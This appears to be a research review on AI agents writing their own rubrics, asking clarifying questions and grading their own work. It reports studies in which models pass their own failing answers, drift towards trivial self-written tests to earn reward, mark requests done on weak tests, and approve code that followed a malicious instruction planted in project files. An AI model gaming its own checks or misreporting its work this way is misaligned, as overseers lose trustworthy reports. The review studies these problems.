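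The near tie with the human rubrics also slightly overstates how well the method works, because RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with the test, but the remaining examples still resemble the test in style and taste. On three more general benchmarks, where a judge with no rubric already averaged 87.0 per cent, the method averaged 87.2.

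The learned rubrics and the human ones also lead to different mistakes. Their verdicts differed on 27 per cent of the RubricBench pairs, and in those cases each was right about half the time. In one pair, the user had pasted 29 numbers without saying what they were. The human rubric included a criterion for asking when context is missing, so the judge using it correctly preferred the response that asked. The learned bank had no such criterion, and the judge using it preferred a confident but shaky calculation.

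### Criteria for an agent's next step

Poor criteria could do more harm to an agent than to a judge, because they can misdirect the agent before there is any result to check. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with deep research agents in *Co-ReAct*. Before each search or page visit, a rubric generator looks at what the agent has found so far and writes a few weighted criteria for the next action. The agent proposes an action, and a separate model checks it against the criteria. If the action fails, the agent gets one more try.

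In one example, an agent had to explain how a video tool called DepthCrafter differs from earlier ones. The criteria required it to open the original paper. The agent first proposed another search, which failed the check. It then opened the paper and found that the tool builds on an existing video model. Without criteria, the same agent had relied on a search snippet and wrongly reported that the developers trained the tool from scratch.

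Kang and colleagues trained the generator on 29,866 decision points from research tasks. At each one, three AI models ranked four possible next actions, and the generator earned more reward when its criteria put the actions in a similar order. On a benchmark of science questions, an agent using the small Qwen3-8B model scored as follows:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 72.76 |
| Untrained generator, with checking | 72.44 |
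| Trained generator, without checking | 74.08 |
| Trained generator, with checking | 74.80 |

The agent scored 0.32 points lower with untrained criteria on about 100 questions. This suggests that the criteria weren't helping, but the drop is too small to establish Kang and colleagues' conclusion that they mislead the agent. The gain from trained criteria was larger but still modest, and part of it may come from extra work, since the agent made 6.5 tool calls per question with them instead of 5.2.

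Kang and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training, write its own criteria, do the research and check its actions against those criteria. Its score on a set of research reports rose 4.4 per cent, or about 1.6 points, to 37.13. Three other ways of using more computation, including having the model criticise and redo its own steps, didn't improve on the plain agent. This is some of the best evidence for self-written criteria in actual work, although the test doesn't separate the effect of writing the criteria from that of checking against them.

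*Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* describes AutoSciRub, a system that writes one rubric for the whole job before a scientific research agent starts. It breaks a vague instruction into separate scientific goals, consults the literature and the available data, and turns the goals into criteria it can check. The agent works to these criteria and uses them to revise its report. On ResearchClawBench, a benchmark of research tasks, using the rubrics raised scores by an average of 2.08 points across three models and 2.95 points across three agent frameworks running the same model. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, the average gain was 16.8 points.

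Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the gains on the first benchmark were much smaller, which is a reason not to expect 16.8 points elsewhere. AutoSciRub also adds reading, checking and revision to the agent's work, so we can't tell from its gains how much writing the rubric first contributes by itself.

### When self-written criteria help

Self-written criteria have helped most when the judge was otherwise easy to fool, as DeepSeek-v3.2 was on RubricBench. They can also help when the request contains precise instructions. On a test of whether responses follow such instructions, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 67.5 to 70.2 per cent when it used its own rubrics. A model can copy an instruction such as "exactly five bullet points" into its criteria and check the response against it without guessing what the user wants.

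Self-written criteria have made an already good judge worse. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B's score across the three general benchmarks fell from 87.0 to 78.5 per cent when it wrote its own rubrics, and its score on ordinary chat fell from 96.1 to 80.7. The prompt told the judge to use only its rubric, so a judge that left accuracy out would have to ignore an invented claim in the complaints summary. Letting the judge report problems outside its rubric, or compare its verdict with one reached without the rubric, would probably prevent some of this harm.

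Criteria that only restate the request have had roughly no effect on average. Results improve when the model has more information to work from. Shen and colleagues supplied sample answers, Gemini's criteria drew on the search results so far, and AutoSciRub reads the literature. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that the rubrics models write unaided are generic and lack detail, and that showing a model rubrics for similar questions makes its own closer to human ones, but more repetitive.

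Testing the criteria before using them also seems to help. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a model tries out its draft criteria on pairs of answers made up for the purpose. With each of four models, this beat a more direct approach on three tests of judging, by 2.7 to 16.7 per cent. An agent could do something similar with the complaints summary by sketching one page about deliveries and one about batteries, then checking whether its rubric distinguishes between them. If it doesn't, the criteria miss a difference the board may care about.

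## Do clarifying questions recover what is missing?

Asking a question can give the agent information that a rubric written from the request alone can't. But the agent has to notice that the request leaves something out, ask about a gap that would change the result, and get an answer it can use. An agent that thinks the manager's request is complete won't ask about the board. Another might ask only whether the page should use bullet points. Even if the agent asks a good question, the manager may reply "just the usual", which is too vague to use.

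In recent tests, agents did a good deal better when they got answers to their clarifying questions. They were much worse at noticing what was missing and choosing what to ask about than at using the answers.

### Removing information from tasks that agents can do

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with complete tasks and removed information from their instructions. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces, such as a file name or a spending limit, and scored each piece on whether the task would fail without it and whether an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces at a time and ran agents on what was left. Some deletions made every attempt fail, some made the results vary, and some did no harm because the agents worked out what was missing.

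The final set contained 285 incomplete tasks of all three kinds, drawn from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. Agents tried each task with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a language model that had the original instructions. It answered questions about the deleted pieces and responded to any other question by telling the agent to use its best judgement. The table shows, for two of the models, the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

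| Model | Benchmark | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MCP-Atlas | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | TheAgentCompany | 62 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | SWE-Bench Pro | 88 | 69 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MCP-Atlas | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | TheAgentCompany | 54 | 29 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 96 | 79 | 79 |

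How far scores fell depends heavily on how Pu and colleagues built the test. They began with tasks that agents could do, and in half of the MCP-Atlas versions they had already seen every attempt fail without the deleted piece. The share of the loss that questions recovered is more informative. It was 55 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 67 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, and about a quarter for both on TheAgentCompany, though the complete-task scores there come from only 13 tasks.

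Questions helped most when the agent couldn't work out the missing information itself. On MCP-Atlas, when tasks lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37 per cent without asking questions, and asking added 41 percentage points. When tasks lacked background knowledge, it solved 92 per cent without asking, and asking added nothing.

### Noticing the gap

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81 per cent of its runs and gained 22 points. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Many of the deletions in that benchmark were harmless, so an agent could often do well without asking. But GPT-5.2's gain shows that asking could recover useful information.

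The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested also rarely asked clarifying questions. They were given 499 research questions with the scope limits, technical terms and stated preferences removed. The table shows what each agent did, as a percentage of runs.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
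| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

Answers to these stripped-down questions scored 60 to 65 per cent lower when judged against the original need. On two other benchmarks the agents showed more awareness, but DR Tulu and Tongyi still asked clarifying questions in at most 2 per cent of runs.

One original question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. They also removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, but the answer still got full marks. An agent that asked about every missing detail would have asked about both.

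Agents that stated an assumption generally lost more quality than agents that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about whether stating assumptions helps. The study's setup may also partly explain why agents rarely asked questions. Their instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete, and an agent could ask for clarification only by holding back its report. The study tested only three agents, so commercial research products may behave differently.

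*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks to test whether agents can tell when to stop. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs in a single detail. An agent that always asks or never asks gets every pair wrong, and one that chooses at random would get at most a quarter right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the 263 pairs right, and 13 of the models got fewer than half.

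Missing details and ambiguous instructions are two of the eight kinds of problem in that test, which also includes broken tools and conflicting evidence, so the overall score only roughly measures how well agents spot incomplete requests. But some agents in the test did notice a problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, some models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

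Vague wording can be harder to notice than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident wrong guess, while deleting the detail sometimes prompted them to ask.

### Asking about the facts that matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about the right things. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and some records. An "operator" standing in for the user knows several facts about the day that the records don't show.

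Planning tasks have the advantage that a solver, a program that finds the best plan, can calculate how much each hidden fact matters. Tang and colleagues define the regret of not knowing a fact $h$ as

$$\Delta_h = \min_{x}\ \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_{h})\}$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $\theta$ is the problem without the fact, and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it. The loss $\ell$ is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The formula finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across the two problems and gives that loss. Unlike the value of information, it needs no estimate of how likely the fact is.

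If the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. In a task about blending sweets, today's price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from 3,250 to 2,800 dollars but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it could be worthwhile.

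Many of the important facts have "twins", which are facts that sound equally important but don't affect the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best routes. The twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't affect them. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts at the same rate, while one that knows what its plan depends on should learn the important fact more often.

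The researchers tested four models with a simulated operator. When the models had all the facts at the start, 5 to 28 per cent of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for the facts, this rose to 58 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, and 98 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything. Before submitting a plan, the other three models learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. On 17 larger problems, they were no better at finding the facts that mattered than at finding the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on these problems and learned 37 per cent of the facts that mattered and 39 per cent of the twins.

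The test is harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Any other constraints?" gets no information. Tang and colleagues needed this rule because otherwise the agent could collect every fact with one question. But a dispatcher who knew that a driver had to be back early might well say so if asked whether anything was unusual today. The infeasible plans therefore show that agents are bad at working out which specific facts matter, but agents would probably fail less often with a helpful colleague.

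Before asking a question, these agents could have checked whether the answer would change their plan. An agent with a solver can plan once with vehicle 1 back by 11:40 and once with an earlier deadline, then ask about the deadline only if the plans differ.

### Questions that people can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took bug reports from a public code-repair benchmark, removed some of the information and let a model ask questions before a coding agent began work. A simulated user answered using the full report. The table shows the results on 250 reports, including results for an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to ask questions.

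| Who asked | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6 | 0 |

GPT-5's questions recovered about 69 per cent of the loss, while those of the smaller, trained model recovered about 75 per cent. That difference amounts to only three bugs, so the smaller model's main advantage is that it asked 41 per cent fewer questions.

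The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained an answer that the shortened one lacked. By this measure, only about two of GPT-5's five questions were answerable. Many of the rest were about things that the person reporting a bug was unlikely to know, such as the order in which internal components run. The answerable questions tended to be about things the person could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. This is only a rough measure of what people can answer, because a real user might know more than they put in the report or might have forgotten some of it.

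Similarly, with the complaints summary, the manager can probably say what is on the agenda, but an agent that asks "How should I weight severity against frequency?" is asking them to do part of its job.

Missing error messages had the strongest link with failure, but the differences between kinds of information were too uncertain to rank them firmly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the details people omit most often aren't the ones that matter most, but their table and text conflict on this point. The table shows error information missing from 65 per cent of the poorly specified reports, which would make it both the most common omission and the one most strongly linked with failure. The text instead gives 65 per cent as the figure for missing expected behaviour.

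When the researchers trained the model without rewarding answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4 per cent of the bugs, barely more than with no questions. They take this as proof that unanswerable questions do harm. But GPT-5 nano's questions were about as hard to answer, and the agent fixed 29.6 per cent with them, so something else must have contributed to the lower figure.

### Real people are less forthcoming

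All these results come from simulated users. To compare these users with people, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants weren't experts in planning, so they could see the hidden facts and a check of whether each plan would work.

People differed most from an ordinary simulated user after the agent submitted a wrong plan. In 43 per cent of their replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated user did this in 7 per cent of its replies.

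The agent's first plan was infeasible more often with the simulated user (48.5 per cent of runs) than with people (32.9 per cent). By the last plan, the figures were 6.1 and 7.6 per cent, a difference of about one session. The agent could revise its plan twice, and the operator could check each version, so a rejection without an explanation was often enough for it to recover. An unhelpful reply would probably matter more if the agent had only one try.

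Success rates measured with simulated users are therefore a poor guide to success with people, and can be too high or too low. Tang and colleagues cite several studies, including *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), as finding that simulated users are too cooperative and make agents look more successful than they are. The researchers tuned a second simulated operator to match their participants and used it for the main results on the 43 tasks. It withheld the correcting fact in 48 per cent of replies.

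The problem is worse when a simulated user gives away the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask, the researchers warn the model in the prompt that information may be missing. When the model asks a question, the simulated user returns exactly the text that they removed. This setup can show how much the missing text helps at different stages of a task, but not whether the model would have noticed the gap on its own or asked about the right thing.

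Even a comparison between two methods can depend on how the simulated user behaves. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that checks each question against the user's earlier answers before the agent asks it. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the method raised the task score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of simulated user is closer to real customers.

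The participants and the simulated users had the answers in front of them, so none of these studies tests what happens when the person doesn't know the answer.

### When Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for their own work. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more as tasks became more complex, but its questions increased faster.

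Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to get diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent), ask for passwords or access (12 per cent), and get approval (11 per cent). Only some of these are clarifying questions in the usual sense, since a request for a password doesn't mean that the person left the task unclear.

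The most common reason people interrupted, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Better questions might have obtained some of that context earlier. But Anthropic counts missing context together with corrections of ordinary mistakes, so we don't know how often people interrupted to supply missing context.

Anthropic takes the increase in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but harder tasks also involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random moments would ask more often on them. Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before making changes, may affect the figures. Claude also classified the sessions itself, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read them to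 check its classifications.

Researchers also can't tell from the records which questions Claude should have asked but didn't. To judge the questions it did ask, they would need to know what it would have done without the answers. They could have a copy of the agent continue with its best guess, then compare the two results. If the code came out the same, the question was unnecessary.

### What questions cost people

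Agents ask less when a prompt tells them the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was present and waiting to answer, and in others that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only if guessing would lead to a factual failure. In 300 runs of each kind, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. With the executive, it asked less than half as many questions and kept about two-thirds of the benefit, so the questions it dropped were less useful on average but still helped.

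A fixed limit on questions had a similar effect when Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on simulated customer-service tasks. With one question per task, the models kept about half of the improvement they got from unlimited questions. They kept 71 per cent with two questions and 80 per cent with three. The models also differed greatly in how well they asked. On telephone support, GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from an average of 5.7 questions, while GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6.

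Counting questions treats a sensible one and a pointless one as equally annoying. Zhang and colleagues instead give a conversation the cost

$$A = \sum_{q}\left[1 + e(q) + w(q)\right]$$

Each question $q$ has a penalty of 1, plus up to 1 for the effort of reading and answering it, $e(q)$, and up to 1 for being avoidable, $w(q)$. An AI judge scores $e(q)$ and $w(q)$. "What is the board voting on?" might have a penalty of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. "How many complaints mention late delivery?" is just as easy to read, but the agent could count them itself, so its penalty might be 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0.

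Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. In 75 per cent of the answers that expressed a preference, they found the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring. Whether the questions were worth asking accounted for nearly all of this, while their length made little difference. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, though, and weren't stopping their own work to answer.

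A strict limit on questions can also hide an agent's failure to ask about what it needs to know. In the shopping tasks, simulated customers had an average of seven requirements that they mentioned only if asked. Even with no limit, the agents discovered just 31 per cent of them.

There is less evidence on delay. In Anthropic's data, 17 per cent of people's interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, but this figure doesn't isolate the time spent waiting for answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person helping with several tasks at once. A question about one task uses attention that the others may need, so it can be better for the agent to keep searching for the information itself. None of these studies measured how often people give up on a task because an agent asks too much, though Zhang and colleagues say larger studies should measure willingness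 to continue.

Questions can also make people less careful, even when they like being asked. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. Each person saw one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

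| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a good recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they accepted more of both the good and the faulty recommendations, and the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed. The recommendations also reflected the preferences they had just given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of a more personal recommendation. The stakes were also low because participants didn't have to live in the flat.

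People were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with such a mistake, and 43 per cent of those with a mistake elsewhere. Someone who had said they would install the lock themselves got a recommendation that fitted this, and could easily overlook the late delivery. Similarly, a manager who has just told the agent that the board is voting on the courier's contract may be less likely to check the delivery figures, which the board will use.

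## Do self-written criteria favour their author, and should someone else set them?

An agent that writes a rubric for the complaints summary and then writes the summary is setting the criteria for its own work. A rubric favours its author if it gives the author's work a higher score than equally good work from someone else. This is a different problem from the incompleteness of the models' rubrics on RubricBench, because an incomplete rubric can still treat every candidate alike.

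The agent can choose standards it already meets. If it counts well but judges severity badly, its rubric may ask for accurate counts and leave severity out. It can write its own style into the standard by requiring the headings and bullet points it would have used anyway. It can set easy tests, such as "mentions product safety", which one vague sentence satisfies, instead of "gives the number of overheating complaints". After writing the page, it can also interpret or revise the criteria leniently, by deciding that a page and a quarter "fits on one page" or adding a criterion that describes what the draft already does.

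All of this can happen unintentionally, because the same habits shape both the rubric and the work. The four routes need different remedies, since stricter grading can't fix a standard that was too easy from the start, and a grader can still apply a better standard leniently.

### Tests that suit the model that wrote them

There is little direct evidence on whether models write rubrics that favour their own work. The nearest experiments have models write exam questions instead.

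In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test and then score all three models' translations. Each model ranked first on its own test. On average, the models ranked 0.26 to 0.55 of a place higher on their own tests than on the other two models' tests. When an independent metric scored the translations, so that only the choice of texts could favour the author, the advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 of a place.

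Xu and colleagues found signs of two of the four routes. Translations scored better when a model wrote the text and its translation together than when it wrote the text alone, which suggests that it avoided what it couldn't translate. Each model's texts on different topics also resembled each other more than they resembled other models' texts, and a model has an advantage in translating its own style. The main tests used languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models write repetitively. Xu and colleagues say these habits are minimal in languages the models know well, so an English rubric may carry less of its author's style.

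In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of bias with seven models and two subjects. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven, then compared this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own test by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score were 60 per cent, the mathematics difference would be about 6 percentage points.

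Most of that advantage came from wrong answers in the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and is marked correct. These errors accounted for 67 per cent of the bias in mathematics and 80 per cent in language understanding. Favoured subject matter accounted for 18 and 11 per cent, and style for 15 and 9 per cent. The exact split is uncertain because another model, o3-mini, replaced human annotators in some of these comparisons.

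The same thing could easily happen with a rubric. If the agent wrongly assumes that the board is voting on the courier's contract, that mistake will shape both the rubric and the page, so the page will get full marks even if the agent doesn't flatter itself or lower its standards.

A simple experiment could directly test whether rubrics favour the models that write them. Several models would write rubrics for the same requests, and an outside judge would apply every rubric to every model's answer. If each model ranked higher under its own rubric than under the others', the advantage would come from writing the rubric.

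### Weak tests for the agent's own code

Coding offers more evidence on easy tests because researchers can compare an agent's own tests with hidden ones. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 software requests, each building on the code the agent had left from the previous one. The agents reported a request as done once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, found that similar mistakes persisted as ten agents extended a single feature. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

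Weak tests alone don't show favouritism, since an agent might test other people's code just as badly. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a more useful comparison, in which tests written after the code caught 14 per cent of its faults and independent tests 25 per cent. The later tests reportedly copy the code's faults, much as the answer keys repeated their authors' mistakes. But even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults, so independence solved only a small part of the problem.

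Agents can also write good tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares their tests with human-written ones on Rust projects by inserting small faults into the code and counting how many the tests catch. Three agents' tests caught 65 to 75 per cent on average, and human-written tests caught 54 per cent. This shows that the agents' tests were sensitive to changes in the code. It doesn't show that they checked for the right behaviour, because a test written to match an existing mistake will also fail when someone changes the code.

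An agent that tests its own tests can miss the same problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that models wrote to check agents' solutions, and describes 16 checkers with requirements that didn't follow from the task. In eight cases, the models tried the checker only on solutions that already met the unjustified requirement. One of these checkers restricted which files a solution could change, and every solution the model tried changed a permitted file. Trying deliberately bad solutions wouldn't have helped either, because the checker could reject them for a valid reason and the unjustified one at the same time.

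Training can unintentionally worsen the problem of easy tests. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez, 2026) describes "permissiveness collapse", which can happen when one model learns to write both code and tests and earns a reward whenever the code passes. Trivial tests earn the most reward, so the model drifts towards them. Nunez proposes rewarding a test only if its results help separate better code from worse, according to a measure of correctness that the model doesn't control.

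Another remedy is to hide the code from the model while it writes the tests. *Code-A1* (2026) uses this rule when one model writes both the code and the tests, but notes that the tests then can't target the flaws in a particular program. A separate tester model can look at the code. An agent that writes a rubric before it drafts the complaints summary faces the same trade-off.

However, self-written standards don't always spoil training. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric and then an answer, while a separate model checked the answer against both that rubric and a reference rubric. Across three instruction-following tests, the trained model scored an average of 3.87 points higher than one trained only against reference rubrics. Self-written rubrics alone worked at least as well as reference rubrics alone.

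A model could earn easy rewards by writing a few trivial criteria, so Yu and colleagues gave the largest bonus for exactly ten criteria and no bonus for five or fewer, or for 15 or more. This discourages short lists, but ten trivial criteria would still earn the full bonus. The model had also already learned from Gemini's examples, and the tasks were full of explicit instructions that it could copy into a rubric. The result shows that self-written criteria can be useful in training when another model checks the work, but it is weak evidence that they would help with requests as vague as the manager's.

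### Lenient marking

Evidence on how models apply criteria is much stronger. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models from five families judge their own and one another's answers. Other people had already set the criteria, so the experiment measures bias in applying a rubric, not in writing one.

The researchers used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". They took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests in total, and used each test as a criterion. On both benchmarks, they knew for certain whether an answer met a criterion. HealthBench has criteria written by doctors for medical conversations. Many of these are subjective, so the researchers treated a majority vote of five judges as the right answer.

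Their measure uses only criteria that an answer fails, and compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own answers with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 12 per cent of the failures in its own answers and 8 per cent of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5. A judge with no self-preference would have a ratio of 1, even if it were lenient, because it would be equally lenient with all the answers. The table gives results for six of the judges.

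| Judge | Instructions (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were clearly more than chance. Self-preference was more common on code. GPT-5 judged 97 per cent of the code criteria correctly, so its very high ratio there describes how unevenly it distributed a small number of mistakes. The ratio may be high partly because a strong model's failures are subtle and hard for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the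 four groups. In the easiest group, it didn't wrongly pass any of its own failures.

On the medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the panel did, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points more. Some judges, including both Llama models, graded themselves more strictly than they graded others. Every model family had a vote in the panel's verdicts, which probably hides some of the bias. Leaving each judge's own family out of the panel raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67.

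Judges favoured themselves more on criteria that penalise something undesirable and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and less on criteria about following instructions. For the complaints summary, this is a mild reason to write "every claim matches a complaint in the files" instead of deducting marks for "makes unsupported claims". The benefit isn't certain, because the researchers compared different criteria, not different wordings of the same criterion.

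A panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On code, the panel's majority vote cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. Including accurate judges mattered more than mixing families. Judges also share mistakes, which weakens the panel. Even on criteria that all 12 models' answers had failed, they agreed more often than they would by chance, which can only happen if they wrongly passed some of the same answers.

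Where a model marks its work also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate the same work in different places. The work appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, in the model's own earlier turn, or in the same response as the rating. Models rated the work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the project's files.

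The models were generous mostly to bad work. In a new conversation, they rated code that passed its tests above code that failed about 99 per cent of the time. This fell to about 92 per cent when the code was in an earlier turn and 89 per cent when the model rated it in the same response as the code. Simply telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, and more reasoning didn't reliably help.

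A developer can easily avoid this effect by giving the work to the same model in a new conversation. But Pombal and colleagues' judges already worked that way, and many still favoured their own answers, so a new conversation removes only one source of leniency.

### A standard set and checked by someone else

In principle, splitting the job between three parties blocks all four routes to bias. The first writes the criteria but doesn't do the work, so they have no reason to reward the worker's strengths or style, or to set easy tests. The second marks the work but didn't do it, so they have no earlier draft to defend. The third does the work and receives specific corrections. Ideally, the person who needs the result writes the criteria, because they know things that the models doing and marking the work don't.

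Cuadron and Gupta's experiment shows that an outside check can help. Left alone, the agents completed an average of 51 per cent of the chains. In another run, hidden tests checked every request, and after a failure the agent was told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the code. Completion rose to 59 per cent. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped as much as about three rounds of reporting only that the code had failed, which is a good argument for marking criterion by criterion.

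When the check wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, completion fell by at most 2 percentage points, because the agents rarely broke good code when asked to repair it. But real repairs sometimes damaged other parts of the program, and the share of chains in which a working feature broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

Anthropic's Outcomes feature, which it launched in May 2026, offers a version of this arrangement to developers. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

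1. The user writes a description of the deliverable for the worker and a rubric for the grader.
2. The worker produces a first version.
3. The platform starts a grader in a new context. The grader can see the work and the rubric but not the worker's reasoning, and it has to give a verdict on every criterion.
4. If anything fails, the worker gets the grader's explanation and tries again. The process ends when everything passes or the worker runs out of attempts. The limit is three by default and can go up to 20.

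In Anthropic's example, the worker had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each one. The grader also opened every source to check the quotations. It rejected the first draft because the section on electricity charges had no figures and a company's net loss came from a news article instead of an official filing. The worker then cited a document from the regulator's website, but the grader rejected it because it was a press release attached to a filing, and the rubric explicitly excluded press releases. The third version passed, after about 13 minutes in total.

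Both sources would have met the request for "named-operator economics". The improvement came from a distinction a person had drawn in the rubric and a grader that opened the link. Anthropic warns that a vague rubric has the opposite effect, since a grader's "default failure mode" is to approve everything. If the criterion is only that the brief covers electricity charges, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief.

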